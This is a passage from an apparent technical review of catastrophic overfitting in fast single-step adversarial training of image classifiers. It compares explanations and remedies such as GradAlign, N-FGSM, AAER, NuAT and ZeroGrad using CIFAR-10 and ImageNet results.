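Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated Wong and colleagues' 30-epoch training at radii up to 16/255, with five random seeds per radius. Plain FGSM worked up to 6/255. Adding a random start extended the limit to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. Free adversarial training also failed at larger radii. Stopping before the collapse preserved some robustness, but at 16/255 the random-start network had 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10 training.

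With longer training, single-step methods fail at smaller perturbations. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's 200-epoch runs, plain FGSM failed above 5/255 and the random-start version above 8/255, even with a smaller step than Wong and colleagues recommend. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reports that training with the recommended step of 10/255 collapses if it continues until the network converges. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. Some of the short runs may therefore have succeeded only because they ended before the collapse.

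Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested Wong and colleagues' idea that the random start helps by adding variety. They ran PGD-10 training but moved every finished perturbation to a corner of the perturbation set. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD-10 training, so a network can become robust without training on perturbations from the interior of the set.

They argued instead that the random start helps mainly by making the perturbation shorter. Length here means the l-2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Plain FGSM moves each of the $d$ colour values by $\epsilon$, which gives a length of $\epsilon\sqrt d$. With a uniform random start and a step of size $\alpha$, some entries stop short of the edge, and the average length is at most

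$$\sqrt d\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}}.$$

For the recommended $\alpha=1.25\,\epsilon$ this comes to about $0.89\,\epsilon\sqrt d$. At a radius of eight levels, the random-start perturbation is thus about as long as a plain FGSM perturbation of seven levels. A shorter perturbation helps because the error of FGSM's linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the length. (GradAlign, the fix that Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, keeps the full step and penalises the nonlinearity instead.)

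If random-start FGSM works better because its perturbations are shorter, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should do just as well. Both versions were trained with early stopping and tested at radius 8/255. Plain FGSM with the shorter step reached 45.35% robust accuracy and the random-start version reached 45.60%, while plain FGSM with the full step reached only 36.35%. Almost all of the benefit in this experiment therefore came from the shorter perturbation.

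Perturbation length may not be the whole explanation, however. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's longer runs at radius 8/255, plain FGSM avoided collapse only with a step of five levels or less. Their random-start version avoided it with an eight-level step, although by the formula above its perturbations had a typical size of about 6.5 levels per colour value, which is above plain FGSM's five-level limit.

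*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) suggests that the random start helps a network recover from collapses rather than avoid them. To test this, the researchers trained a network without a random start but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The network collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust, whereas one trained with the random start alone collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches.

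Shortening the step is a simple way to guard against catastrophic overfitting. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports that plain FGSM with a step of 4/255 does not collapse. But a shorter step trains the model on a smaller set of perturbations than the attacker may use, so robustness at the full radius is still difficult to get.

### Collapse without FGSM

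Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also trained on a different one-step attack, a single iteration of DeepFool. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear around the image and estimates the smallest change that would alter the predicted label. It then applies that change with a margin, here 2%. The perturbation is therefore larger for images farther from the boundary between two classes, while plain FGSM always moves by the same amount.

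This training also collapsed. At radius 8/255, PGD-10 accuracy began to fall between epochs 36 and 38 and reached zero around epoch 65, while accuracy under one-step DeepFool rose. The decline took nearly thirty epochs, whereas FGSM training collapsed in little more than one. Training at 6/255 did not collapse.

The two attacks failed in different ways. After the FGSM collapse, the full step overshot the misclassified images. After the DeepFool collapse, longer perturbations still did more damage than shorter ones, but the attack had begun to produce perturbations too short to change the label. Input gradients grew during the collapse, which probably shortened the perturbations, because the boundary appears closer to the image in a linear estimate when the slope is steeper.

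The collapse therefore does not require a fixed step length. However, the experiment does not rule out the sign operation as a cause, because under the l-infinity norm, the smallest change that crosses a linear boundary also moves every colour value by an equal amount, up or down according to the sign of a gradient. FGSM and one-step DeepFool clearly both rely on a single linear approximation, and both fit Tramèr and colleagues' argument that training can weaken the attack it uses.

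### Robust overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting differs from the similarly named robust overfitting, in which a network trained with multi-step attacks keeps getting more robust on its training images while its robustness on new images slowly declines. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained a PreAct-ResNet18 with PGD for 200 epochs. Its robust accuracy on test images peaked at epoch 108 and then gradually fell.

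Robust overfitting is a gap between training images and test images under the same attack. Catastrophic overfitting is a gap between a weak attack and a strong one on the same images. A log distinguishes them as follows:

| Accuracy | Catastrophic overfitting | Robust overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Training attack, training images | jumps | keeps rising |
| PGD, training images | falls to almost zero | keeps rising |
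| PGD, test images | falls to almost zero | declines slowly |

The middle row is the most useful because PGD accuracy on training images moves in opposite directions in catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting. A single-step method can suffer from either. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, reducing the random-start step size from 10/255 to 7/255 prevented catastrophic overfitting, but the network still showed robust overfitting.

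### Recognising a collapse

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli define catastrophic overfitting as a sudden rise in accuracy under the training attack and a simultaneous sudden fall under a stronger attack, on both training and test images. *SORA* (2026) describes the same pattern, with accuracy rising under FGSM and falling under PGD.

To check a training run for collapse, one can set aside a few hundred training images and, after every epoch, measure accuracy on them under the training attack and under PGD-10 at the training radius. The run has collapsed if PGD-10 accuracy drops to almost zero while accuracy under the training attack holds steady or rises. The drop can take many epochs, as in the DeepFool run, so a widening gap between the two accuracies is a more reliable sign than how fast PGD-10 accuracy falls.

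Several cheaper checks can miss the collapse:

- **Clean accuracy** stays high, as it did in Wong and colleagues' collapsed runs.
- **Other one-step attacks** may fail along with the training attack. Kurakin and colleagues found that training on any one of their one-step attacks increased robustness to all the others.
- **Shortened FGSM perturbations** reveal a completed FGSM collapse but not one in progress. When Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tested their network batch by batch, accuracy rose at every length they tried while PGD-10 accuracy was falling to zero.
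- **PGD with very few steps** can also fail, as the three-step attack did in Pan's experiment.

The training losses can provide a warning of false robustness. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, divided the loss on FGSM examples by the loss on the corresponding clean images. A working attack gives a ratio above 1. When they trained a small network on MNIST with FGSM, the ratio rose at first, then fell rapidly, dropping below 1 after about 2,000 iterations. With multi-step training, it rose and levelled off. Tracking the ratio takes almost no extra computation because plain FGSM training already computes both losses, one for the attack and one for the weight update.

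However, averaging the change in loss across images can hide the first signs of catastrophic overfitting. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a thesis on single-step training, examines the change for each image separately. It finds that the attack lowers the loss on a few images before the collapse, while the network as a whole is still robust.

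## First explanation: the loss stops being nearly linear

FGSM relies on the loss being nearly linear in the perturbation, so curvature is an obvious possible cause of the collapse. On this view, the loss around each image stays nearly linear early in training, then becomes curved, and the single step begins to miss the harmful perturbations.

### A loss that hides its peak

Take one image and look only along the direction of the FGSM step. Let $d$ be the distance moved in colour levels, from 0 to a radius of 8, and suppose that the loss rises above its value on the clean image by

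$$r(d)=0.05\,d\,(8-d).$$

The slope is $0.05\,(8-2d)$, which is 0.4 at $d=0$. The linear approximation therefore predicts a rise of $0.4\times 8=3.2$ at the edge, $d=8$, and FGSM jumps there. The actual rise at the edge is $0.05\times 8\times 0=0$. PGD with steps of two levels goes first to $d=2$, where the loss is up by 0.6 and the slope is still positive, and then to the peak at $d=4$, where the loss is up by 0.8 and PGD stops because the slope is zero.

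Suppose the network has two classes and a clean loss of 0.1, so it gives the correct label a probability of about 90%. After the FGSM step, the loss and the probability are unchanged. At $d=4$ the loss is 0.9 and the probability of the correct label is 41%, so the network misclassifies the image. Any step between roughly two and six levels would have fooled it. If most images had a loss of this shape, accuracy under FGSM would match clean accuracy, even though PGD would fool the network on almost every image.

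A second network has the same clean loss, but its loss rises steadily by $0.05\,d$. Its highest loss on this line is 0.5, at $d=8$, where the correct label still has a probability of 61%, so the network is robust along the whole line. FGSM finds this point, so the training loss is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the first network. Minimising the FGSM loss therefore favours the first network, which is easier to fool and is the bad solution that Tramèr and colleagues described.

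### GradAlign

To see whether real networks bend like this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured what they call gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradient at an image and at a random point nearby:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\big],$$

where each entry of $\eta$ is uniform between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The cosine is 1 if the loss is linear across the perturbation set and about 0 if the two gradients are perpendicular. In their FGSM run that collapsed around epoch 23, alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single epoch. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations dropped with it.

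Their fix, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss:

$$\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. Because the cosine ignores length, a network cannot lower the penalty just by shrinking its gradients. They have to point the same way.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained on full-length FGSM steps with this penalty, and training did not collapse at any radius they tried on CIFAR-10, including 24/255 and 32/255, or in runs of up to 200 epochs. The networks matched PGD-10 networks in clean accuracy and came closer to them in robustness than the other fast methods did. The penalty also helped two-step PGD training, which collapses too when the radius is large enough.

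The penalty slows training because it is made of gradients, and lowering it requires differentiating through a gradient calculation, which is known as double backpropagation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that training took three times as long as FGSM training. This uses up most of the time saved by one-step training, and they hoped someone would find a way to get the same effect without the slowdown.

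On ImageNet, GradAlign was unnecessary at 2/255 and 4/255, where plain FGSM already works. At 6/255, FGSM with a random start collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM did not, the reverse of what happens on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not have the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds, so this difference may be due to chance.

### A collapse in a network with four filters

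A ResNet-18 has too many parts for anyone to see where the curvature comes from, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. They trained it on CIFAR-10 using FGSM at a radius of 10/255. Each filter computes a weighted sum over each small patch of the image, and the ReLU unit for that patch is on only if the sum is positive. Even this network showed catastrophic overfitting, and its PGD accuracy and gradient alignment fell together.

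One filter had turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, which detects edges and strongly amplifies fine-grained noise. It kept its direction for the rest of training, but its incoming and outgoing weights grew much larger than those of the other three filters. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, its value before the collapse.

The mechanism is simple enough to write down. For a network with one filter, let $u_i$ be the outgoing weight for patch $i$, let $a_i$ be 1 if the filter's unit for that patch is on for the clean image and 0 if it is off, and let $b_i$ be the same for the noisy image. The cosine between the two gradients is

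$$\frac{\sum_i u_i^2\,a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2\,a_i\;\sum_i u_i^2\,b_i}}.$$

Only units that are on in both images add to the numerator of the cosine. Suppose there are 100 patches with equal outgoing weights. An ordinary filter might have 50 units on for each image, 48 of them shared, for a cosine of $48/50=0.96$. The Laplace filter gives mostly negative outputs on the clean image, so perhaps four units are on. With noise too faint to see, 49 units are on, including two of the original four, and the cosine is $2/\sqrt{4\times 49}\approx 0.14$.

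Andriushchenko and Flammarion also proved that, with random initial weights and in the limit of many filters and patches, such a network has a gradient alignment of at least 0.5 at any radius. The alignment is close to 1 when the radius is small compared with the patch values. Their ResNet-18 started training with an alignment of 0.85. This helps to explain why FGSM training works at first, since the attack is nearly exact while the network is close to its initial state.

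The small network shows that a collapse requires neither depth nor a huge number of weights, and that one filter can be enough to destroy local linearity. But the theorem covers only the random starting weights, and the formula describes only the damage once a Laplace filter exists. Neither explains why FGSM training produces that filter, or why it does so suddenly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also looked for the filters responsible in deep networks and found none, so the curvature there may come from many small changes spread over the layers.

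### Penalties that use loss values

Double backpropagation is necessary only because GradAlign compares gradients. One can also test for linearity with loss values alone. If the loss is linear, its value at a point between two others is the weighted average of their values. ELLE, a method from 2024, penalises departures from this rule. It draws two random points $x_a$ and $x_b$ from the perturbation set and a random weight $t$ between 0 and 1, and adds to the training loss a multiple of

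$$\Big(L(x_c)-(1-t)\,L(x_a)-t\,L(x_b)\Big)^2,\qquad x_c=(1-t)\,x_a+t\,x_b.$$

In the worked example, with $x_a$ at $d=0$, $x_b$ at $d=8$ and $t=1/2$, the two ends have equal loss and the midpoint's loss is 0.8 higher, so the penalty is $0.8^2=0.64$. The penalty is zero for the network whose loss rises steadily. Computing it takes three extra forward passes and ordinary backpropagation through them, with no gradients of gradients.

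*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) derives a related penalty from the linear approximation error, the difference between the loss at a perturbed point and its linear estimate from the gradient at the image. It also rescales the step, arguing that FGSM's fixed step size is the main cause of the collapse.

### Checking several lengths along the step

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) also attribute the failure to the fixed step size. They accept that the loss becomes curved, but argue that the problem is the length of the perturbation, not its direction. They call it decision boundary distortion, meaning that the network resists the full step but a shorter step in the same direction fools it.

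Distortion is measured on the images that the network classifies correctly both clean and after the full FGSM step. It is the share of these images that the network gets wrong at one or more of 100 points tested along the step. In a 200-epoch run of fast adversarial training at radius 8/255, distortion appeared at epoch 22, just as accuracy under PGD-7 fell sharply. It disappeared around epoch 45, and robustness came back. Distortion returned shortly after epoch 70, and the network never recovered. Two multi-step methods showed no distortion at any point.

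The repair follows directly from the diagnosis. After computing the perturbation $\delta$ in the usual way, their method runs the network on $c$ evenly spaced points,

$$x+\tfrac{1}{c}\delta,\;\; x+\tfrac{2}{c}\delta,\;\dots,\;x+\delta,$$

and trains on the nearest one that the network misclassifies. If it classifies all of them correctly, it trains on $x+\delta$. If it already gets the starting image wrong, it trains on the clean image. In the worked example with $c=4$, the points are at 2, 4, 6 and 8 levels. The network is already wrong at 2, where the loss is 0.7, so the method trains there. This isn't the worst point, but it is a harmful one, and FGSM had missed it.

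Each extra point requires one forward pass and no backward pass. If forward and backward passes count equally, an update takes $c+4$ passes, compared with four for FGSM and six for two-step PGD. In practice, Kim and colleagues found their method slightly faster than two-step PGD even at $c=4$. It ran for 200 epochs at radius 8/255 without a collapse, but was a little less robust than two-step PGD at the end. Its accuracy under PGD-7 was close to 100% on training images and far lower on test images, so robust overfitting remained.

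Kim and colleagues tested whether the method works only because it trains on smaller perturbations. They recorded the average perturbation size in each epoch and ran ordinary fast training with that size as its radius. This control run collapsed, so choosing the size separately for each image evidently matters. The result is some of the better evidence that the shape of the loss along the step contributes to catastrophic overfitting.

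But distortion along the step can't fully explain the failure. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's experiments, testing shorter steps revealed neither an FGSM collapse in progress nor a completed DeepFool collapse, so searching only along the step direction would have missed both.

### Images whose loss falls under attack

In the worked example the loss climbs and comes back to where it began. With a slightly sharper bend it would end up lower than it began, and the attack would have made the image easier to classify. Lin, Yu and Liu (2023), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, call such images abnormal adversarial examples. With a random start $\eta$ and an attack step $\delta$, an example is abnormal if

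$$L(x+\eta+\delta)<L(x+\eta).$$

They counted these examples while training with random-start FGSM on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 16/255. The loss surface was visibly more curved around the few that appeared before the collapse than around other images. At epoch 9, when the network collapsed, the number of these examples rose 19-fold, and by epoch 10 it was about 66 times the earlier level. Within epoch 9, robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly zero in 18 weight updates, while the count rose from 0 to 70.

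Lin and colleagues propose a vicious circle in which a slightly nonlinear loss produces a few abnormal examples, and training on them makes the loss more nonlinear, which produces more abnormal examples. To test this, they dropped the abnormal examples from training. The collapse still happened, but later, which suggests that abnormal examples speed up the collapse but don't start it.

Their regulariser, AAER, therefore keeps these examples and penalises them. With $n$ abnormal examples in a batch of $m$, it adds

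$$\lambda_1\frac{n}{m}\,\Big(\lambda_2\,C+\lambda_3\max(V_{\text{abn}}-V_{\text{norm}},\,0)\Big)$$

to the loss. $C$ is the average amount by which the attack lowered the loss on the abnormal examples. $V_{\text{abn}}$ is the average squared change that the attack step causes in the network's output scores on those examples, and $V_{\text{norm}}$ is the same for the normal ones. The last term is therefore positive only when abnormal examples react more strongly to the attack than normal ones do.

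FGSM training already computes every quantity in the formula, so AAER is almost free. Two groups timed these methods against random-start FGSM, each on its own hardware:

| Training method | Time relative to random-start FGSM | Timed by |
|---|---|---|
| AAER | 1.02 | Lin and colleagues |
| Several lengths, $c=3$ | 1.2 | Kim and colleagues |
| Two-step PGD | 1.4 to 1.5 | both |
| GradAlign | 3.3 | Lin and colleagues |
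| GradAlign | 4.3 | Kim and colleagues |
| PGD-7 | 3.5 | Kim and colleagues |
| PGD-10 | 5.4 | Lin and colleagues |

By Kim and colleagues' measurements, GradAlign is slower than the seven-step training it was meant to replace.

AAER prevented the collapse at radii up to 32/255 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But it needed different values of $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ for almost every radius and dataset, and searching for them uses up part of the computation that single-step training saves.

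Lin and colleagues also tested each part of the penalty separately at 16/255. The count and $C$ did not prevent the collapse, alone or together, and robust accuracy stayed at 0%. The term that compares output changes gave 9.77% robust accuracy by itself and 23.29% with the count, against 23.87% for the full penalty. Adding $C$ mostly improved clean accuracy. So $C$, which refers directly to the falling loss that defines an abnormal example, was the least important part for robustness. Most of the protection came from limiting how far the outputs move under attack.

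### Penalising the change in the outputs

Two methods from the Indian Institute of Science limit that movement on every image. In guided adversarial training, or GAT, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, train on

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2^2,$$

where $f$ is the list of class probabilities. The first term is the loss on the clean image, and only the second involves the attack. They add the same squared gap to the quantity that the attack maximises. At the clean image the gap is zero and so is its gradient, which means the term can guide the attack only from some other starting point. GAT therefore first moves every pixel up or down at random, by half the radius on CIFAR-10. It also drops the term from the attack in every second iteration, for variety.

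The aim here is a flat loss more than a linear one. If the outputs barely change anywhere in the perturbation set, the loss barely changes either, so it has little curvature to make FGSM inaccurate. Sriramanan and colleagues say that this smoothing makes FGSM's linear assumption more credible, and the FGSM and PGD losses stayed close throughout their training. They reported higher robust accuracy with GAT than with any earlier single-step method, and slightly higher than with plain PGD training. GAT needs roughly one extra forward and backward pass per image, for the clean copy.

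The group's next method, NuAT, which Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Towards Efficient and Effective Adversarial Training*, treats the whole batch together. It stacks the output changes into a matrix with one row per image and replaces the squared gap with the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\|f(x_{\text{adv}})-f(x)\|_*.$$

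This norm is never smaller than the square root of the summed squared gaps, so keeping it small also keeps GAT's penalty small. Unlike GAT's penalty, it is larger when the attack changes the outputs of different images in different directions. If the outputs of two images each move a distance of 1, the nuclear norm is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ when they move in the same direction and 2 when the directions are perpendicular, while GAT's penalty is the same in both cases. *SORA* reports that the usual penalty strength, $\lambda=4$, works for about ten classes, but that with more classes the network fails to learn unless $\lambda$ is reduced to 1.

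The worked example shows that this kind of penalty can miss large changes in the outputs at points where training doesn't evaluate it. At $d=8$ the outputs are exactly the same as on the clean image, so the penalty is zero, although the gap at $d=4$ is large. Starting from a random point helps because it changes where the step begins and ends, but it may not help enough. *Make Some Noise* (2022) found that both GAT and NuAT collapsed at larger radii with their default training. The clean accuracy of the NuAT networks fell to 71% at 10/255 and then rose to 80% at 16/255, which is typical of networks that have stopped being robust. The paper also found that neither method collapsed when its penalty was added to an attack with stronger starting noise.

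Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer*, avoid the weakness by computing a few better points with PGD. They penalise the distance between the network's output scores on an FGSM example and on a PGD example of the same image. In the worked example, these are the scores at $d=8$ and $d=4$, which differ greatly. During ordinary FGSM training, this distance stayed small at first and grew rapidly when the collapse began. To save time, they run a three-step PGD attack on only one image per batch, and report that this was enough to prevent the collapse.

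### Cause or description?

All these methods suppress some form of curvature, and most of them prevent the collapse, at least up to some radius. This is consistent with curvature causing the collapse, but does not prove it. A collapsed network has a curved loss almost by definition, because it resists FGSM but fails under PGD, and PGD cannot beat FGSM on a linear loss. Low gradient alignment in such a network therefore confirms that the collapse happened, but is little evidence of its cause.

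*Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (Sivashankar, 2021) reports from experiments on a simple network that high local linearity may be enough to prevent the collapse but isn't necessary. This makes sense because FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient. Suppose a loss with two inputs has gradient $(1,\,0.01)$ at one point and $(0.01,\,1)$ at another. The cosine between them is 0.02, as low as in a collapsed network. But if both entries stay positive everywhere in the set, the loss rises with each input and FGSM's corner is still the worst point. Only bends that reverse the sign of a slope can make FGSM miss the worst point, but GradAlign also penalises bends that leave the signs unchanged.

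Timing doesn't establish the cause either. Alignment and PGD accuracy fall in the same epoch, as one would expect if they were two measurements of a single event. Abnormal examples appear earlier, which makes them a better candidate for a cause. But Lin and colleagues also found them in multi-step training, which didn't collapse in their experiments, and removing them only postponed the failure.

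The strongest evidence that curvature plays a causal role comes from experiments that change it. GradAlign keeps the full FGSM step and alters only how the network responds to nearby inputs, and the collapse disappears. This shows that the loss has to become strongly curved for training to collapse, and that preventing this curvature is an effective treatment. It doesn't explain why the loss becomes curved in the first place.

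Lin's later thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), still closely links abnormal examples to the onset of the collapse. But it proposes that the collapse originates in "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which let the network classify examples from the training attack correctly without becoming robust.

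## Second explanation: the single step is badly placed or badly sized

Penalties such as GradAlign change the network so that FGSM's single step works on it. Changing the step instead takes less computation, adding almost none to FGSM's. If the collapse happens because FGSM's perturbations lack variety, a step with a better starting point or length should prevent it.

A step can literally be in the wrong place under the l-0 norm, which counts the entries an attacker changes, regardless of how much each one changes. The attacker can alter only a few pixels and must choose which. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against $l_0$ Bounded Perturbations*, attribute catastrophic overfitting in this setting to one-step attacks that perturb the wrong locations. Under the l-infinity norm, the attacker can change every pixel, so misplacement is harder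 to see. Most of the evidence there comes from changing the step and checking whether catastrophic overfitting still occurs.

### Stronger noise and no clipping

Wong and colleagues drew their random start from inside the perturbation set and clipped the result back into it. N-FGSM, the method that *Make Some Noise* introduced, drops both restrictions:

1. Draw every entry of the noise $\eta$ uniformly between $-2\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$.
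2. Compute the gradient of the loss at $x+\eta$.
3. Add $\epsilon$ times the sign of that gradient, which gives $\delta$.
4. Update the weights on $x+\delta$, without clipping $\delta$ to the radius.

This method takes two forward and two backward passes, the same as FGSM. Its paper treats the noise as data augmentation, like cropping or flipping an image, with the attack applied afterwards. On this view, the radius limits the gradient step but not the total distance from the original image.

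Clipping does harm because it can cancel the gradient step. Suppose the radius is eight colour levels, the noise raises a colour value by 12 levels, and the gradient there is positive. N-FGSM raises the value by another 8, for a total change of 20. Clipping would reduce that change to 8, the same as if the noise alone had been clipped, so the gradient step would have no effect. On average, clipping cancels a quarter of an eight-level step when the noise ranges up to 8 levels, and half of it when the noise ranges up to 16. The stronger the noise, the more a clipped perturbation resembles random noise, and training on random noise gives little robustness except at small radii. In the group's experiments at 8/255, clipping reduced robust accuracy, and the reduction was larger with stronger noise.

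Without clipping, the noise has to keep pace with the step. The group trained a PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it at 8/255 with 50-step PGD from ten starting points, with these results in per cent:

| Noise range | Step of 8/255 | Step of 10/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 47.93 | 0.00 |
| 8/255 | 48.16 | 49.68 |
| 16/255 | 48.12 | 49.77 |

The amount of noise hardly matters with the shorter step, but with the longer one, weak noise leads to a collapse and stronger noise prevents it. Training with a step of 12/255 collapsed even with a noise range of 8/255.

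These results are awkward for Andriushchenko and Flammarion's view that a random start helps mainly by making the perturbation shorter. With noise up to $k$ and a step of $\alpha$, the average squared length of an N-FGSM perturbation is

$$d\left(\frac{k^2}{3}+\alpha^2\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of colour values. For $k=2\epsilon$ and $\alpha=\epsilon$ this is $\tfrac73 d\epsilon^2$, a length of about $1.53\,\epsilon\sqrt d$. Plain FGSM's perturbation has length $\epsilon\sqrt d$, and the clipped random start's about $0.89\,\epsilon\sqrt d$. The longest of the three is the one that avoids the collapse. Nor does it help to count only the part of the perturbation that relies on the linear approximation, since N-FGSM's gradient step is exactly as long as FGSM's.

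The group suggests that the noise smooths the loss. The networks it trained with N-FGSM had an almost linear loss around the image, much like networks trained with GradAlign. Their input gradients also stayed small, while those of collapsed networks grew by several orders of magnitude. Because the perturbation ends somewhere different each time, bending the loss around one end point plausibly does less to lower the training loss. If this is right, N-FGSM keeps the loss from curving as well as improving the attack, so its success is no evidence against the curvature explanation.

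A simpler experiment suggests that varying the step helps. The group multiplied the ordinary random-start perturbation by random factors between 0 and 1. This avoided the collapse at every radius they tried, up to 16/255, and gave higher robust accuracy than Kim and colleagues' search for the right length, without the extra forward passes that search requires.

N-FGSM avoided the collapse on CIFAR-10 at 20/255 and 24/255, though at 24/255 the network classified only 40% of clean images and 15% of attacked images correctly. On ImageNet at 6/255, its accuracy under attack was 17.12%, slightly above that of the ordinary random start, while plain FGSM collapsed to 0.08%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the opposite at that radius, so results this close to the limit probably depend a good deal on chance and the learning rate.

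### Gradients close to zero

FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry. If an entry is 0.001, the colour value moves up by the full radius, and if a weight update shifts the entry to $-0.001$, the value moves down by the same amount. At a radius of 8/255, the value swings by 16 levels, though this barely affects the loss. In *ZeroGrad*, Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) argue that these near-zero entries cause the collapse. Adversarially trained networks tend to have sparser input gradients, so more entries lie near zero as training goes on, which would explain why the collapse comes late.

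They also offer a reason for its suddenness. If the perturbation $\delta$ counts as a function of the weights, the gradient of the training loss has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;+\;\Big(\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

Training uses only the first part to update the weights. The argument assumes that the weights are at a local minimum, where the two parts cancel. When an entry of the input gradient crosses zero, the sign function jumps and the second part becomes enormous. The first part must then be equally large to cancel it, so the update to the weights is huge. The assumption is weak because training with only the first part does not steer the weights towards values at which the two parts cancel.

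In their experiments, the weights of three convolutional filters and the perturbations for a fixed minibatch all changed abruptly in the same epoch as the collapse. When they trained with the smallest 35% of gradient entries removed, the jump in the perturbations disappeared. However, that network did not collapse, so most explanations would predict no jump.

ZeroGrad starts at a random point in the perturbation set, computes the gradient there, and sets the smallest gradient entries for each image to zero. It then takes a step of $2\epsilon$ in the direction of the remaining signs and clips the result. Colour values with a zeroed gradient stay where the random start put them. Zeroing these entries weakens the attack only slightly. For the gradient $(0.5,\,-2,\,0.1)$ and a radius of 0.1, FGSM's estimated rise in the loss was 0.26, and removing the weakest entry reduces it to 0.25.

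The method needs the same number of passes as FGSM, plus a sorting operation. After 30 epochs at 8/255, accuracy under 50-step PGD was 47.55% on CIFAR-10 and 25.08% on CIFAR-100, whereas training with Wong and colleagues' recommended step of 10/255 collapsed. But the share of entries to remove depends on the dataset (35% on one and 45% on the other), the radius and the size of the network.

A small gradient entry doesn't necessarily change sign near the image, so Golgooni and colleagues also tried a more selective method, MultiGrad. It computes the gradient at three random points near the image and changes only the colour values whose gradient has the same sign at all three. Robust accuracy was slightly higher, at 47.85% and 25.31%. MultiGrad needs four forward and four backward passes, twice as many as FGSM, though the three attack gradients can be computed in parallel.

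The step can also move colour values with small gradients less. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) replaces the l-infinity step with an l-p step and uses no noise. For a linear loss, the best step of a given l-p length moves each colour value in proportion to $|g_i|^{1/(p-1)}$, where $g_i$ is the gradient for that value. With $p=11$, a colour value whose gradient is a thousand times smaller than another's moves half as far, and as $p$ grows the step approaches FGSM's. Combined with a penalty on changes in the output scores, the method reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack in the CIFAR-10 setting of Pan and Yao's benchmark, with 1.42 times the computation of FGSM. One of its three runs still ended in catastrophic overfitting.

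### Starting from an earlier perturbation

Noise varies the step's starting point, but is unlikely to fool the network by itself. A perturbation that has fooled the network before might be a better starting point. Free adversarial training already reused perturbations in this way.

FGSM-PGI, from *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, starts each step from information accumulated earlier in training. Each step therefore continues an earlier attack, which brings it closer to PGD without the extra passes. FGSM-UAP starts from a universal perturbation, a single pattern that raises the loss on many images.

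On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Pan and Yao measured 49.89% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for FGSM-PGI and 49.44% for FGSM-UAP. They are 33% and 28% slower than FGSM, respectively. FGSM-PGI's attack still takes one gradient step, but training used 2.54 GB of graphics memory compared with 1.39 GB for FGSM, probably because it has to store past perturbations. The extra memory is trivial for CIFAR-10 but could be a burden for ImageNet. FGSM-UAP needs only 1.40 GB, as expected if many images share a pattern. FGSM-UAP uses about 1.5 times as many passes as FGSM, according to the operation count in the experiments for LIET, a later method.

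### Label information in the step

Label information elimination training (LIET) targets a different fault in the step. FGSM computes its gradient from the correct label, so the perturbation may contain clues to that label, as Kurakin and colleagues had suspected. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) argues that these clues eventually dominate the network's predictions. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (2025), which introduced LIET, adds that after a collapse the label information from some images transfers to others.

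One test computed an FGSM perturbation for each class on a plain grey image and measured how well the label information in these perturbations transferred to real images. In five runs, this transfer rose gradually early in training and jumped when PGD accuracy collapsed. It was strong at 16/255 but weak at 8/255, where FGSM also collapses, so transferable label information is at best a partial explanation at the smaller radius.

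LIET tries to remove the clues by shifting the starting point:

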